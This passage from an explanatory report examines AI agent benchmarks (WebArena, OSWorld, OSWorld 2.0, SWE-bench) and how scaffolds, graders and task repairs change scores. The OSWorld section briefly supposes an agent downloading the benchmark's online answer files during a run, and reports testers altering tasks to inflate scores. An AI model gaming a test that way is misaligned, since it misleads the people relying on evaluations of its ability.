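| Version | Scaffold | Model | Score | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | WebTactix, which uses tree search | DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.3% | February 2026 |
| Original | OpAgent, with separate planning and clicking models | Gemini 3 Pro and a specially trained Qwen model | 71.6% | January 2026 |
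| Original | ColorBrowserAgent | GPT-5 | 71.2% | December 2025 |
| Original | Claude Code with GBOX, a tool for finding items on screenshots | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% | October 2025 |
| Original | Operator, OpenAI's browser agent | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent model | 58.1% | January 2025 |
| Original | Unstated; limit of 100 steps | Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | 50.3% | October 2026 |
| Verified | Unstated; uses page code and screenshots | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | March 2026 |

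The best agents are now about level with the students from 2023, but the scores in the table aren't strictly comparable. WebTactix's 74.3% is 594 passes out of 799 tasks, because its developers left out 13. Counting those 13 as failures would lower the score to 73.2%. The graders can also differ. *Surfer 2* (2025), which presents another web agent, replaced the single GPT-4 judge with a majority vote among five GPT-4.1 judges.

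Much of the progress on the tracker came from scaffolds. The tracker lists four scores for the same May 2024 version of GPT-4o: 13.05% for the WebArena team's baseline, 19.2% with tree search, 23.5% in a scaffold called BrowserGym and 37.2% in one called WebPilot. The scores come from separate reports, so other settings may have differed too.

With a weak setup, a newer model can score lower than an older one. GPT-5.5 reached 38.2% in the audit by Gan and colleagues, even after human correction, while the older GPT-5.4 scored 67.3% on Verified. The tasks and graders were different, but that probably doesn't account for most of the gap. The agents in the audit had at most 25 steps, and in 32 of the 102 failures examined, the main cause was scrolling up and down without finding anything new.

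The table probably understates what current models could do, because the top scores all date from February 2026 or earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, includes launch results for several tests of computer use but not for WebArena.

### What shared templates do to the score

The 812 tasks aren't 812 independent tests. An agent that can find the best-selling product for January can probably find it for February too, so the second task adds little information. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent tasks the benchmark is worth:

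effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of tasks, *m* is the average number of tasks per template (about 3.4), and *ρ* is the correlation between results on tasks from the same template. The benchmark's 812 tasks are equivalent to 812 independent tasks if *ρ* is 0, about 370 if it is 0.5, and 241 (the number of templates) if it is 1. For a pass rate of 67%, the corresponding 95% margins are ±3.2, ±4.8 and ±5.9 points. GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.2 by 1.9 points on Verified, which is too small a gap to mean much in any of these cases.

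The true correlation is somewhere in between. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 passed every task in only four of 61 templates. Tasks from one template can differ a lot in difficulty. For example, "Fork metaseq" requires copying one code repository, while "Fork all repos from Facebook" requires copying many. But GPT-4 failed most tasks overall, and the correlation may be different for an agent that passes 70%.

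*WebArena Verified* averages within each template first and then across templates, so that a template with many variants does not dominate the score. If an agent passes all five tasks from one template and fails the only task from another, it passes 83% of the tasks but scores 50%.

Averaging by template doesn't stop developers from tuning their agents to the benchmark. All the tasks are public and use the same few websites, so a developer who studies one failure and adds a hint to the prompt may fix three or four tasks at once. *Surfer 2* reports adding short prompts for each category of site, and notes that OpenAI had already used prompts for individual sites.

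Some agents do this kind of tuning themselves during the test. Agent Workflow Memory, which scored 35.5% with GPT-4, saves the procedures from runs it judges successful and uses them on later test tasks. A later task may differ from an earlier one only in a detail such as the date, so the pass rate doesn't show how much of the gain would carry over to new kinds of task.

Gan and colleagues tested written guides. The guide for a question about the best-selling products of January 2023, for example, named the report to open, the dates to enter and the number of rows to check. With a limit of 15 steps, corrected passes rose from 53 to 56 on the 143 tasks with a guide and stayed at 5 on the 22 without one. The difference is small enough to be chance. Even a larger gain would be weak evidence about unfamiliar websites, because directions to a report in one store's admin pages don't help in software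 with different menus.

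## OSWorld: tasks on a desktop computer

OSWorld, which the XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released in April 2024, gives the agent a whole desktop computer rather than only a browser and a few websites, as in WebArena. Each task runs in a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) with Ubuntu Linux, an internet connection, and ordinary programs such as Chrome, the office suite LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP.

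The benchmark has 369 tasks. Eight of them need Google Drive, and most testers leave those out because Google accounts are hard to use in automated tests, so published scores usually cover 361. Most tasks are a small part of a larger job, such as adding page numbers to a document or exporting a spreadsheet as a CSV file. Epoch AI's review of the benchmark cites a count by Abhyankar and colleagues in which the median task takes six clicks, keystrokes or text entries. About 12% of tasks take more than 20. In the original study, college students took a median of two minutes per task and completed about 72% of them.

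The scaffold shows the model the screen as either a screenshot or an accessibility tree. An accessibility tree is a text description of the elements on the screen, made for assistive software. The model replies with short Python scripts that move the mouse and press keys, though in many tasks it can avoid most of the clicking by editing files with a script.

### One task and its grader

Every task has its own set-up script and grader. In one task, the user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big to click and asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit". The set-up script opens the spreadsheet at 260% zoom. When the run ends, the grader checks only whether the zoom level has gone down.

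This grader is too lenient. Epoch AI found that clicking the wrong part of the zoom bar can shrink the sheet to 10%, which is useless to the user but still passes.

Set-up scripts can also go wrong. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes a task in which the agent must copy a picture to the cursor's position in a document. The script opens the document in LibreOffice and presses the down key eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line. If LibreOffice is still loading, those key presses have no effect, and the agent will fail even if it puts the picture at the cursor.

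As in WebArena, some tasks (about 8%) are deliberately impossible, usually because the application lacks the feature the user wants. An agent that reported every task as impossible would therefore score about 8%, more than the 5% GPT-4o scored in XLANG Lab's 2025 tests.

### The July 2025 repair

The developers spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before the first release. Over the next 15 months, OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI, ByteDance and others still reported about 300 problems. A team of about ten people spent roughly two months on repairs, and XLANG Lab released the result as OSWorld-Verified.

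| Kind of problem | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Websites change | Travel sites redesign their pages, and the grader can't find what it looks for | Check the page's address instead of its code |
| Websites block agents | The ticket site SeatGeek turns away automated visitors | Use a similar site, Ticketek |
| Dates pass | No places are left within a four-month booking period | Extend the period to eight months or more |
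| Instructions are vague | "Resize" could apply to an image or to one layer of it | State the scope, file format or location |
| Graders are too strict | A missing "$" sign makes a correct spreadsheet fail | Ignore formatting that doesn't affect the content |
| Set-up is too fast | The script presses keys before the document opens | Wait until the file is open |

Agents also found correct solutions that the task writers hadn't thought of. The writers had marked a request to change the background of the code editor VS Code as impossible, but an agent could do it by installing an extension. Another task was to join two CSV files, with no instruction on what to do with the second file's header row. The repaired grader accepts every sensible way of joining them.

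Many of the reports came from companies whose models are tested on OSWorld. A company has more reason to report a grader that wrongly fails its model than one that wrongly passes it, so repairs like these probably raise scores more often than they lower them.

XLANG Lab also made it possible to run OSWorld-Verified on Amazon's cloud service, with up to 50 machines at once, which cuts a full test from over ten hours to minutes. Testers had been running the virtual machines on their own computers, and the speed of the computer could affect the score. For its verified leaderboard, XLANG Lab runs each developer's agent itself. It had found that testers rarely reported the faults they came across, and that some had altered tasks in their own copies to get higher scores.

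The best agent in the 2025 rerun, CoACT-1, scored 60.76%, still below the students.

### What Epoch AI found after the repair

Epoch AI reviewed a version from after the July repair and still found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. One reviewer checked every task, and a second independently reviewed a random sample.

Some of these errors are wrong answers. One task asks for the median price in a table, and the stored answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. Some graders also require something the user never requested. In one task, the user asks to see rental cars in Boston from the 10th to the 11th of next month without mentioning a time of day, but the agent passes only if it sets the pickup and drop-off times to noon. Another task refers to an "IMDB Top 30 list" that the reviewers could not identify.

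Many more tasks are ambiguous without being broken. In one, the user wants the first text box on a slide aligned to the right. This could mean moving the box or moving the text inside it, and on two of the slides the box belongs to a group, so it isn't clear which box is first. One reviewer considered the task fatally ambiguous, while the other correctly guessed that it meant aligning the text in the top box of each group. Epoch AI was surprised by how often guessing the meaning was the hardest part of a task. A model can therefore lose points on OSWorld even if it is able to operate the software.

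The students passed 72% of the tasks, so Epoch AI suggests that ambiguity affects at most 28%. The true share could be higher, because a student could pass an ambiguous task by guessing right, as the second reviewer did.

About 10% of the tasks also depend on live websites, whereas WebArena uses copies of sites. In one task, the agent must find the cheapest hotel in New York for the coming weekend. The grader checks for elements at exact positions in the code of TripAdvisor's pages, so a redesign would make the task impossible to pass. An agent with internet access could also download one of the benchmark's answer files during a run, because they are online. Epoch AI knew of no agent that had done so.

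### Comparing scores from different dates

XLANG Lab wrote that its July 2025 update mainly changed graders, and reworded instructions only when necessary, to keep old and new scores comparable. But Epoch AI reported that the update changed most of the instructions as well as most of the graders. XLANG Lab kept editing after the update, and had reworded another 10% of the tasks by the time Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark. Many people also shorten "OSWorld-Verified" to "OSWorld", so "OSWorld" can mean the original tasks, the July 2025 tasks or any later version.

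Scores can therefore change even if the agent stays the same. Suppose that 36 of the 361 tasks have errors that make them impossible to pass, and that XLANG Lab repairs them all. An agent that can do half of the repaired tasks gains five points. If websites change and break a few other tasks, it loses some of that gain. When one model's 2025 score and another's 2026 score differ by five points, the whole difference may come from changes to the tasks and websites.

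Much larger differences are still meaningful. The best scores were below 10% at first, had reached almost 70% when Epoch AI wrote its review, and have since passed 80%. No plausible amount of repair could explain a rise of that size.

The newest scores on the short tasks are close together. In June 2026, R&D World listed Claude Mythos Preview at 85.4%, Claude Fable 5 at 85.0% and GPT-5.5 at 78.7%, all from the developers' own documents. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) gives 83.4% for the later Claude Opus 5. A score of 85% on 361 tasks has a 95% margin of error of about ±3.7 points, so the three Claude scores are effectively tied. All four scores are above the students' 72%. If a tenth of the tasks are still seriously flawed, there may be little room left to improve.

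*OSWorld-Pro* evaluates the same kind of task in more detail by dividing over 300 tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals. Language models judge whether the agent met each one. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% on this version, about eight points lower than on OSWorld. Part of the difference may come from agents reaching the right result by an unexpected route that skips a subgoal.

### OSWorld 2.0

*OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) replaced the short tasks with 108 long workflows. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as a task in the first version.

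In one workflow, the agent has to file an expense claim. It needs the company's guidelines, which are open on the screen, to find the right account codes. The receipts are in an email account, the travel charges are on a bank's website, and the employee's details appear only in an earlier claim. While the agent is working, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. Some of the evidence is inconsistent, so the agent should ask the user about it before submitting.

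To make such tasks repeatable, the developers built 31 websites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat, and filled them with consistent records for an imaginary user. When the agent asks a question, a language model plays the user and answers only from a fixed set of facts about the task. The test software sends the messages that arrive during the run.

The developers tagged only ten of the 108 tasks as changing while the agent works, and only six as requiring it to consult the user. Much more common difficulties are combining several sources (46 tasks), placing things precisely on the screen (45), and working out something the instructions leave unstated (43).

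The workflows also draw less directly on professional practice than their subjects suggest. About 90% came from a small group of trained annotators, who learned the software from tutorials and documentation and took ideas from online discussions and their own work. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but were too expensive to supply more than a small fraction.

The grader checks the final state against an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task, in any order. Most checkpoints are ordinary programs that inspect files or records. Language models judge things like whether an email is appropriate, and these judgments make up 11.53% of the total score. Before accepting a task, the developers had two people complete it and then ran several leading agents on it to look for loopholes. For example, a grader that checked only the stops on a walking route would also have accepted a driving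 route.

### Completion and partial score

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. On OSWorld 2.0, it completed 20.6% of the tasks but earned a partial score of 54.8%, with maximum reasoning effort, up to 500 steps, and several tool calls allowed per step.

Both numbers come from the same checkpoints. A task counts as complete only if the agent meets every checkpoint. The partial score is the sum of the weights of the checkpoints the agent met, and the weights in each task add up to 1. If the agent in the expense example gets everything right except one account code, it might earn 95% of the credit without completing the task.

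Near misses like this explain only part of the gap. If an agent had the same independent chance *p* of meeting each of 27 checkpoints, its average partial score would be *p* and its completion rate would be *p*²⁷, so a completion rate of 20.6% would imply a partial score of about 94%. Opus 4.8's partial score is far lower, at 54.8%, so its misses must be concentrated in certain tasks. The tasks it completed account for 20.6 of those 54.8 points. The other 34.2 points come from the remaining 79.4% of tasks, on which it earned about 43% of the credit on average.

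The typical unfinished task was therefore less than half done. Many runs fell far short of the strict threshold, which *OSWORLD 2.0* describes as a hard "last mile". In an analysis of one run per task, 31% of Claude Opus 4.7's runs and 19% of GPT-5.5's earned no credit.

The agents often failed because they lost track of a constraint, missed a message that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, or didn't check the result. They rarely failed because they couldn't click the right button or write the right code. Longer tasks gave them more chances for such lapses. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that a person could do in under 45 minutes, and none of those that would take a person more than 163 minutes.

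The choice of measure can change the ranking. GPT-5.5 had a higher partial score than Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). Completion matters more to someone who wants to hand over a whole job, since an expense claim with the wrong amount may be worse than no claim. Epoch AI charts completion, while Steel.dev's tracker ranks agents by partial score.

Completion is more sensitive to grading errors, though. If every task had 27 checkpoints, each with a 1% chance of rejecting correct work, about 24% of the tasks would be impossible to complete, while a perfect agent's partial score would fall by only about one point. But partial scores depend on how the task writers weighted the checkpoints, and they can't be compared with pass rates from the first OSWorld.

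### The newest scores on OSWorld 2.0

These are the seven highest-scoring agents and models on Steel.dev's tracker, each with its best listed score:

| Agent or model | Partial score | Completion | Who ran it, and on what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic; August release with further fixes |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% | Simular; release not listed |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not listed | OpenAI; offline tasks from the August release |
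| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6% | Not listed | Anthropic; earlier task files |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.5% | Not listed | OpenAI; offline tasks from the August release |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | Not listed | Google; offline tasks from the August release, best of three runs |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta; August release |

The best completion rate has doubled since June, although the tasks have changed since then. Partial credit on unfinished tasks has risen too. By the same calculation as before, Claude Fable 5.1 averages 62% on the tasks it doesn't complete. Simular Sai averages about the same on its unfinished tasks but completes far fewer tasks. It also completes fewer than Muse Spark 1.3, even though Sai's partial score is six points higher.

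The tracker does not include two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026) and GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

Almost every score in the table comes from the company that made the model or agent. Cost is probably one reason outsiders seldom repeat these tests. In the developers' June runs, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, or roughly $7,800 for all 108 tasks.

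### Why 77.9% and 72.6% are not comparable

The two companies' own documents show that Claude Fable 5.1's apparent 5.3-point lead over GPT-6 Astra comes from comparing scores on different tests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an average of five runs at maximum reasoning effort on the August 2026 release of the tasks. Anthropic included corrections that the benchmark's developers had made since that release, and fixes to set-up and grading scripts that it had reported to them. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the checkpoints that need a model to grade them, whereas the June tests had used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Fable 5.1 ran with its production safeguards on and scored zero on any task where they intervened, which probably lowered its result.

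OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra only on the tasks in the August release that work without internet access. It reported the model's best score across effort levels but no completion rate. Its results table has no OSWorld 2.0 score for Claude Fable 5.1. According to a footnote, the Claude scores in the table use the official settings, without the modified tasks and grading in Anthropic's system card.

Claude Opus 5 makes it possible to estimate how much these differences matter, because it has been through both versions of the test and two others:

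| Partial score of Claude Opus 5 | Who ran it | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 75.4% | Anthropic, for the Claude Fable 5.1 system card | August release with further fixes |
| 70.6% | Anthropic, for the Claude Opus 5 system card | Earlier task files |
| 70.2% | The benchmark's developers, as OpenAI reports | Offline tasks from the August release |
| 68.31% | Snorkel AI, which helped to develop the benchmark | Release not listed |

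The same model's scores differ by as much as seven points. Anthropic warns that its newer results replace its earlier ones and can't be compared directly with scores on earlier releases, because the task files differ. Its results for Claude Fable 5 rose from 66.1% to 72.9%, a larger increase than for Opus 5.

Claude Fable 5.1 scored 2.5 points more than Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's test, and GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4 points more than Opus 5 in OpenAI's. Relative to Opus 5, the two models are almost level, so nearly all of the apparent 5.3-point lead comes from the difference between the tests.

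This correction is rough. It assumes that the fixes and the choice of tasks affect every model equally, but Claude Fable 5 gained 6.8 points between Anthropic's two tests while Claude Opus 5 gained 4.8. An error of two points in either direction would put one of the models ahead, so these figures don't show which is better at using a computer.

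## How the parts of a scaffold change what a model achieves

A scaffold can be a short loop that runs shell commands, or a large program with its own editor, trimming rules and checks. Each of the parts below can change a score even if the model, the tasks and the grader stay the same.

| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Set out how the model should work and format its replies | Include a worked example of a repair |
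| Search and edit commands | Turn the model's text into operations on files | Replace lines 40 to 44 with new text |
| Trimming | Makes room for new steps by shortening old output | Keep only the start and end of a long test log |
| Error messages | Report what went wrong | Show the syntax error and undo the edit |
| Retries | Give the model another turn after a failure | Ask it to continue an unfinished reply |
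| Self-checks | Test the work before the grader does | Run the project's own tests on the patch |
| Stop rule | Ends the run | Submit the existing edits when the money runs out |

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and shows that most combine several kinds of loop, so they don't fall into neat types. But three well-known designs differ enough to show what the parts of a scaffold do.

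### Three designs on the same bug

In the hypothetical bug from the first section, a function stops reading "1h 30m" after the hour.

SWE-agent gives the model commands designed for it. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued in *SWE-agent* that models need their own interface to a computer, much as programmers need a code editor. The model would search the library with a command that lists up to 50 matches and, if there are more, prompts the model to narrow the search. It would then open the right file in a viewer that shows 100 numbered lines at a time, and repair the function with a single command that specifies a range of lines and the new text. A linter, a program that looks for mistakes in code, checks every edit. If the edit breaks the syntax, the scaffold discards it and shows the model the error. Otherwise the viewer displays the changed lines, and the model can test the function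 on "1h 30m" and submit.

Agentless has no free loop. In the design that Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, describe, the model answers a fixed series of questions and never chooses what to do next:

1. The model reads the issue and a list of the project's files, and picks the suspicious ones. A text-similarity search suggests others.
2. It sees an outline of the top three files, picks the relevant functions, reads their code and picks the places to edit.
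3. It writes 40 candidate patches, and up to 40 candidate tests that should reproduce the bug.
4. The scaffold discards any test that doesn't show the bug in the old code, and chooses the most common of the rest.
5. It keeps the patches that break the fewest existing tests, then those that pass the new test, and submits the most common one.

mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a shell. The model would find the function with `grep`, print part of the file, and make the change with `sed` (a text-replacement command) or a short Python script. There is no special viewer, linter or trimming. The scaffold finds the command in the text of the reply, so the model doesn't even need a built-in format for tool calls, as Gulati points out.

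OpenHands is a broader platform than any of these, giving the model a terminal, a file editor and a web browser. It began as OpenDevin, an open-source alternative to the commercial coding agent Devin.

In 2024, Agentless with GPT-4o solved 32.0% of SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task selection from SWE-bench, at $0.70 per task. SWE-agent solved 18.3% with the same model at $2.53 per task. Agentless had 40 patches to choose from, but it still solved 26.7% with only four. Letting GPT-4o choose its own next step, as SWE-agent does, apparently hurt its results more than it helped.

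But a fixed pipeline can't go back to add files it missed. In 18% of tasks, the files Agentless picked at the start didn't include every place the real fix changed. Xia and colleagues also found that the best commercial agents outperformed Agentless when the issue gave no clue about where the bug was.

### Which parts of SWE-agent mattered in 2024

Yang and colleagues changed one part of SWE-agent at a time and ran GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite:

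| Version | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| No worked example in the instructions | 16.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search that shows matches one at a time | 12.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| All old output kept, instead of the last five results | 15.0% |
| Edit command without the linter | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
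| Plain shell, with a worked example | 11.0% |

On 300 tasks, a three-point difference is nine tasks, and the standard error of an 18% pass rate is about 2.2 points, so the smaller differences could be chance. The drop from removing the edit command is less likely to be chance. Without that command, SWE-agent solved 23 fewer tasks and did no better than a plain shell.

GPT-4 Turbo was bad at editing files with shell commands, and one failed edit often led to more. An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but that chance fell to 57.2% after one failure. The linter helped by rejecting broken edits before the model built on them.

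A badly designed tool could also be worse than no tool. With the search tool that showed matches one at a time, the model tended to look through every match, which used up its budget and filled its context window.

Edit formats differ in how they fail. SWE-agent's line numbers go out of date whenever an earlier edit moves the code, so the viewer has to refresh after each change. Agentless has the model supply the old text and its replacement, and the edit fails if the model misquotes the old text. A `sed` command can change the wrong code without raising an error. For example, if the faulty line is `return total` and another function contains the same line, a simple substitution changes both. The University of Washington's *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* attributes a growing share of the failures that remain as models improve to this gap between what a model intends and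 what the scaffold does.

### When old output fills the window

Test logs, search results and file contents all stay in the history, and a small context window fills up quickly. Suppose a model has a window of 20,480 tokens, and each run of the tests prints a log of 24,000 characters, or about 6,000 tokens. Between test runs, the model reads code and makes small edits. After the third test run, the history looks like this:

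| Content, oldest first | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Instructions | 800 |
| Issue text | 300 |
| Code extracts, replies and short outputs | 4,000 |
| Three test logs | 18,000 |
| Total | 23,100 |

This is 2,620 tokens too many, even before leaving room for a reply. If the scaffold keeps the instructions and deletes the oldest text after them, it removes the issue first, then more than half of the code extracts and replies. The model then has three long test logs and no description of the bug, so it may start fixing an unrelated failure. If the scaffold instead cuts the two older logs to 512 characters each, the history shrinks to about 11,400 tokens and still includes the issue.

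A third option is to keep everything and end the run when the window is full. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared this option with trimming on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, with a 20,480-token window. The trimming version shortened old tool results once the history reached half the window. It left the four newest results whole and kept the start and end of the others, with a lower length limit for older results. It never shortened the issue or the model's own replies.

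The number of complete solutions rose from 43 to 72. The version with trimming solved 34 tasks that the other version failed, and failed five that the other solved. The same settings also helped three other models, including Devstral, whose solutions rose from 22 to 53.

However, Lewis's second version also detected stalled work and prevented a few predictable command errors, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects from the effect of trimming. The second version also let runs continue for longer. The model took about twice as many steps, and the input tokens used per solution rose from roughly 0.88 million to 1.12 million.

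The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks from the raw counts, because tasks from the same project resemble one another. When Lewis compared results by project and corrected for multiple tests, the rise in complete solutions on Verified was no longer significant. The rise on SWE-bench Pro, from 31 to 72 solutions out of 316 in a 49,152-token window, remained significant.

Trimming's advantage disappeared as the context window grew. On the same 169 Verified tasks, the version with trimming solved 87 and the version without it solved 76 when the window was 43,008 tokens. At 262,144 tokens, they solved 101 and 102. Trimming recovered about half of the 59 solutions lost with the smallest window, though this is approximate because Lewis ran the window sizes at different times.

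In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four models on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, changing only how the scaffold handled old text. Shortening the history, instead of stopping the run when the context window was full, raised the average pass rate by 35.7 points with a 32,000-token window but by only 2.7 points with a 128,000-token window. Without shortening, 78.7% of runs overflowed the small window and 8.7% overflowed the large one. The largest model, Nemotron-3 550B, still gained about six points in the large window.

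The choice of method mattered much less. Deleting old tool output gave similar pass rates to asking the model to summarise the history, and the cheapest approach was to delete first and summarise only if necessary. Fan and colleagues also let models retrieve deleted output, but the models rarely did, and their accuracy didn't improve.

Trimming can also remove too much. In an experiment on WebArena-Lite, the agent initially kept only the latest full web page in its history. Keeping the latest two raised its score on the development tasks by 12 points, according to *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026).

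### Errors, retries and checks

Some failures come from the scaffold more than the model. Vats and Golev tested three scaffolds with two models and found that each scaffold had its own typical pattern of failures with both models.

A model can correct a mistake on its next step if the error message reaches it in a usable form. The scaffold built by Fan and colleagues returns errors from failed tool calls as ordinary output instead of crashing the run. After each edit to a Python file, it also checks for syntax errors and undefined names and adds any it finds to the result. SWE-agent reports when a command succeeded but printed nothing, because an empty reply would be ambiguous.

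A model may still repeat the same failing action. Fan and colleagues' scaffold sends a reminder after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failing calls. In one of Lewis's runs on a Django task, the model repeated an earlier call without having edited any source code, and the scaffold sent it a message to stop repeating calls and try another approach.

Even a small gap in a scaffold's retry rules can lower its score. Model services limit the length of a reply, so a long one can end in mid-sentence. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran Qwen3.8-27B on 445 Verified tasks in three scaffolds. When a reply hit the limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 runs ended this way and 33 failed. Its pass rate was eight to nine points below those of the other two scaffolds. With a higher limit, passes on the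 73 most affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 runs, though chance could explain the increase.

How well a model can check its own patches depends on the quality of its tests. Agentless produced a test that reproduced the bug for 213 of the 300 tasks. When Xia and colleagues applied the real fix, only 94 of these tests passed, so the other 119 would have failed a correct patch. Using the tests still raised the number of solved tasks from 81 to 96, partly because Agentless ignored the new test if no patch passed it. For 126 tasks, at least one of the task's 40 patches was correct, so better selection could have solved up to 30 more.

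The same problem affects checks on when to stop. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes a desktop agent that can't end a task until a check returns a verdict with findings and a reason. The scaffold confirms only that these are present, so a confident but wrong verdict can still end a task that was possible. The scaffold also detects a save only if the agent used the keyboard shortcut, so an agent that saves through a menu may be reminded to save again.

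A stop rule can also let unfinished runs pass. SWE-agent submits whatever edits exist when a run exceeds its $4 budget, so an agent that has fixed the bug but is still testing can pass.

### Does a capable model need only a shell?

Recent models clearly don't need SWE-agent's special commands to edit files. GPT-4 Turbo scored 11.0% on SWE-bench Lite with a plain shell in 2024. By July 2025, mini-SWE-agent, which also gives the model just a plain shell, had reached 65% on SWE-bench Verified, according to SWE-bench. The SWE-agent team later reported 74% with Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude Opus 5 has since scored 97.0% with the same scaffold. The early and later scores aren't directly comparable, because the task selections differ and contamination may have raised the later ones.

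A full commercial scaffold adds little for the strongest models on these tasks. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5.5 without internet access in two scaffolds and compared its results on 391 tasks. It passed 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent and 95.1% in Claude Code, a difference that was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They also ran Claude Opus 5 on the 45 hardest tasks with parts of Claude Code removed. Removing only the file-editing tools or only the shell changed the result by at most one task, but 45 tasks are too few to rule out a loss of several points.

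General ability isn't enough, though. The model also has to be good at using a shell. Fan and colleagues compared a full set of tools with a shell alone on Verified:

| Model | Full tools | Shell only |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% |

Mistral Medium 3.5 scored slightly higher than Nemotron-3 550B with the full tools, but 24 points lower with only a shell. Nearly a third of Mistral's shell-only runs ended without editing any file. With only a shell, Nemotron made larger edits in fewer calls, and its cost per task fell from $2.33 to $1.11. The shell-only version also lacked the automatic checks after edits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the commands.

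Stronger models can also do without some instructions. In the same study, requiring Nemotron-3 30B to write and update a plan raised its pass rate from 13.6% to 25.2%, mainly because it kept working until it had tried an edit. For Nemotron-3 550B, the same requirement did not clearly change the pass rate but cut the cost by about 30%, because the model spent less time rechecking finished work.

Adding scaffolding can even lower a model's score. In *LongHarness Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning over long inputs rather than software repair, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 60% with no scaffold, 68% in mini-SWE-agent and 40.5% in OpenCode.

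Some parts of a scaffold have to act while the model isn't running, so a stronger model can't replace them. Suppose the model starts a web server to test a repair. The server runs until something stops it, and the scaffold won't call the model again until the command finishes. However capable the model is, it can't interrupt the command, so the scaffold needs a timer. EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, stops each shell command after 60 seconds by default in its version of the mini-SWE-agent test. A good model will often avoid the problem by running the server in the background or setting its own time limit, but the timer is still necessary for when it does neither.

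The same applies to a reply that hits the length limit, since only the scaffold can request the rest. A model can help avoid filling the context window, for example by printing only the last 20 lines of a log, but once the history no longer fits, the scaffold has to shorten it or end the run. In mini-SWE-agent, which doesn't trim the history, 11 of Qwen3.8-27B's 45 runs on the hardest tasks ended because the window was full. Most of these runs were on tasks the model also failed in the other scaffolds, so trimming would probably have rescued only a few.

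A model also cannot use information that the scaffold leaves out. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* reports an attempt to train a model to do without scaffold improvements. Training reproduced the gains from better tools and prompts on a separate planning benchmark, but on WebArena-Lite it did not reproduce the gain from the second web page when the model no longer received that page.

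## What the agent may see and use

The observation is what the scaffold shows the model at each step, and the action space is the set of things the model may do in reply. A coding agent reads and writes text, so testers have little choice about either on SWE-bench. On a website or a desktop, the tester has to decide how to turn the screen into model input and the model's reply into actions. These choices partly determine which skill the benchmark measures.

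Suppose an agent has to open the "My Account" page of a shop. If the scaffold sends a screenshot, the model has to find the link in the image and give its position. If the scaffold sends an accessibility tree, the link is a line such as "link [1312] 'My Account'", and the model only has to reply "click [1312]". If the agent can query the shop's database, it may not need the page.

| Format | What the model works with | Skill it calls for |
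|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | An image of the screen | Reading the image and locating items in it |
| Accessibility tree | A text list of labelled elements | Picking the right element without seeing the layout |
| Page source | The HTML code behind a web page | Finding the relevant parts among formatting code |
| Mouse and keyboard | Clicks, typing and shortcuts | Operating menus, forms and windows |
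| Code or shell | Scripts and commands that change files directly | Programming and knowledge of file formats |
| Programming interface (API) | Requests that a program sends straight to a service | Reading documentation and writing correct requests |

### Changing the format on WebArena

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AgentOccam*, tested how much the format matters on WebArena's 812 tasks, using GPT-4 Turbo throughout. In their notation, a function *f* turns the history of the run into the model's input, and a function *g* turns the model's reply into a browser action. (Their *f* does the same job as *c* in the first section.) They changed only these two functions, starting from WebArena's own agent and adding one change at a time:

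| Version, each adding to the one above | Pass rate | Tokens of observation per step | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena's own agent | 16.5% | 2,210 | 6.2 |
| Fewer kinds of action | 25.9% | 1,652 | 13.3 |
| Whole page instead of scrolling | 31.7% | 3,376 | 12.7 |
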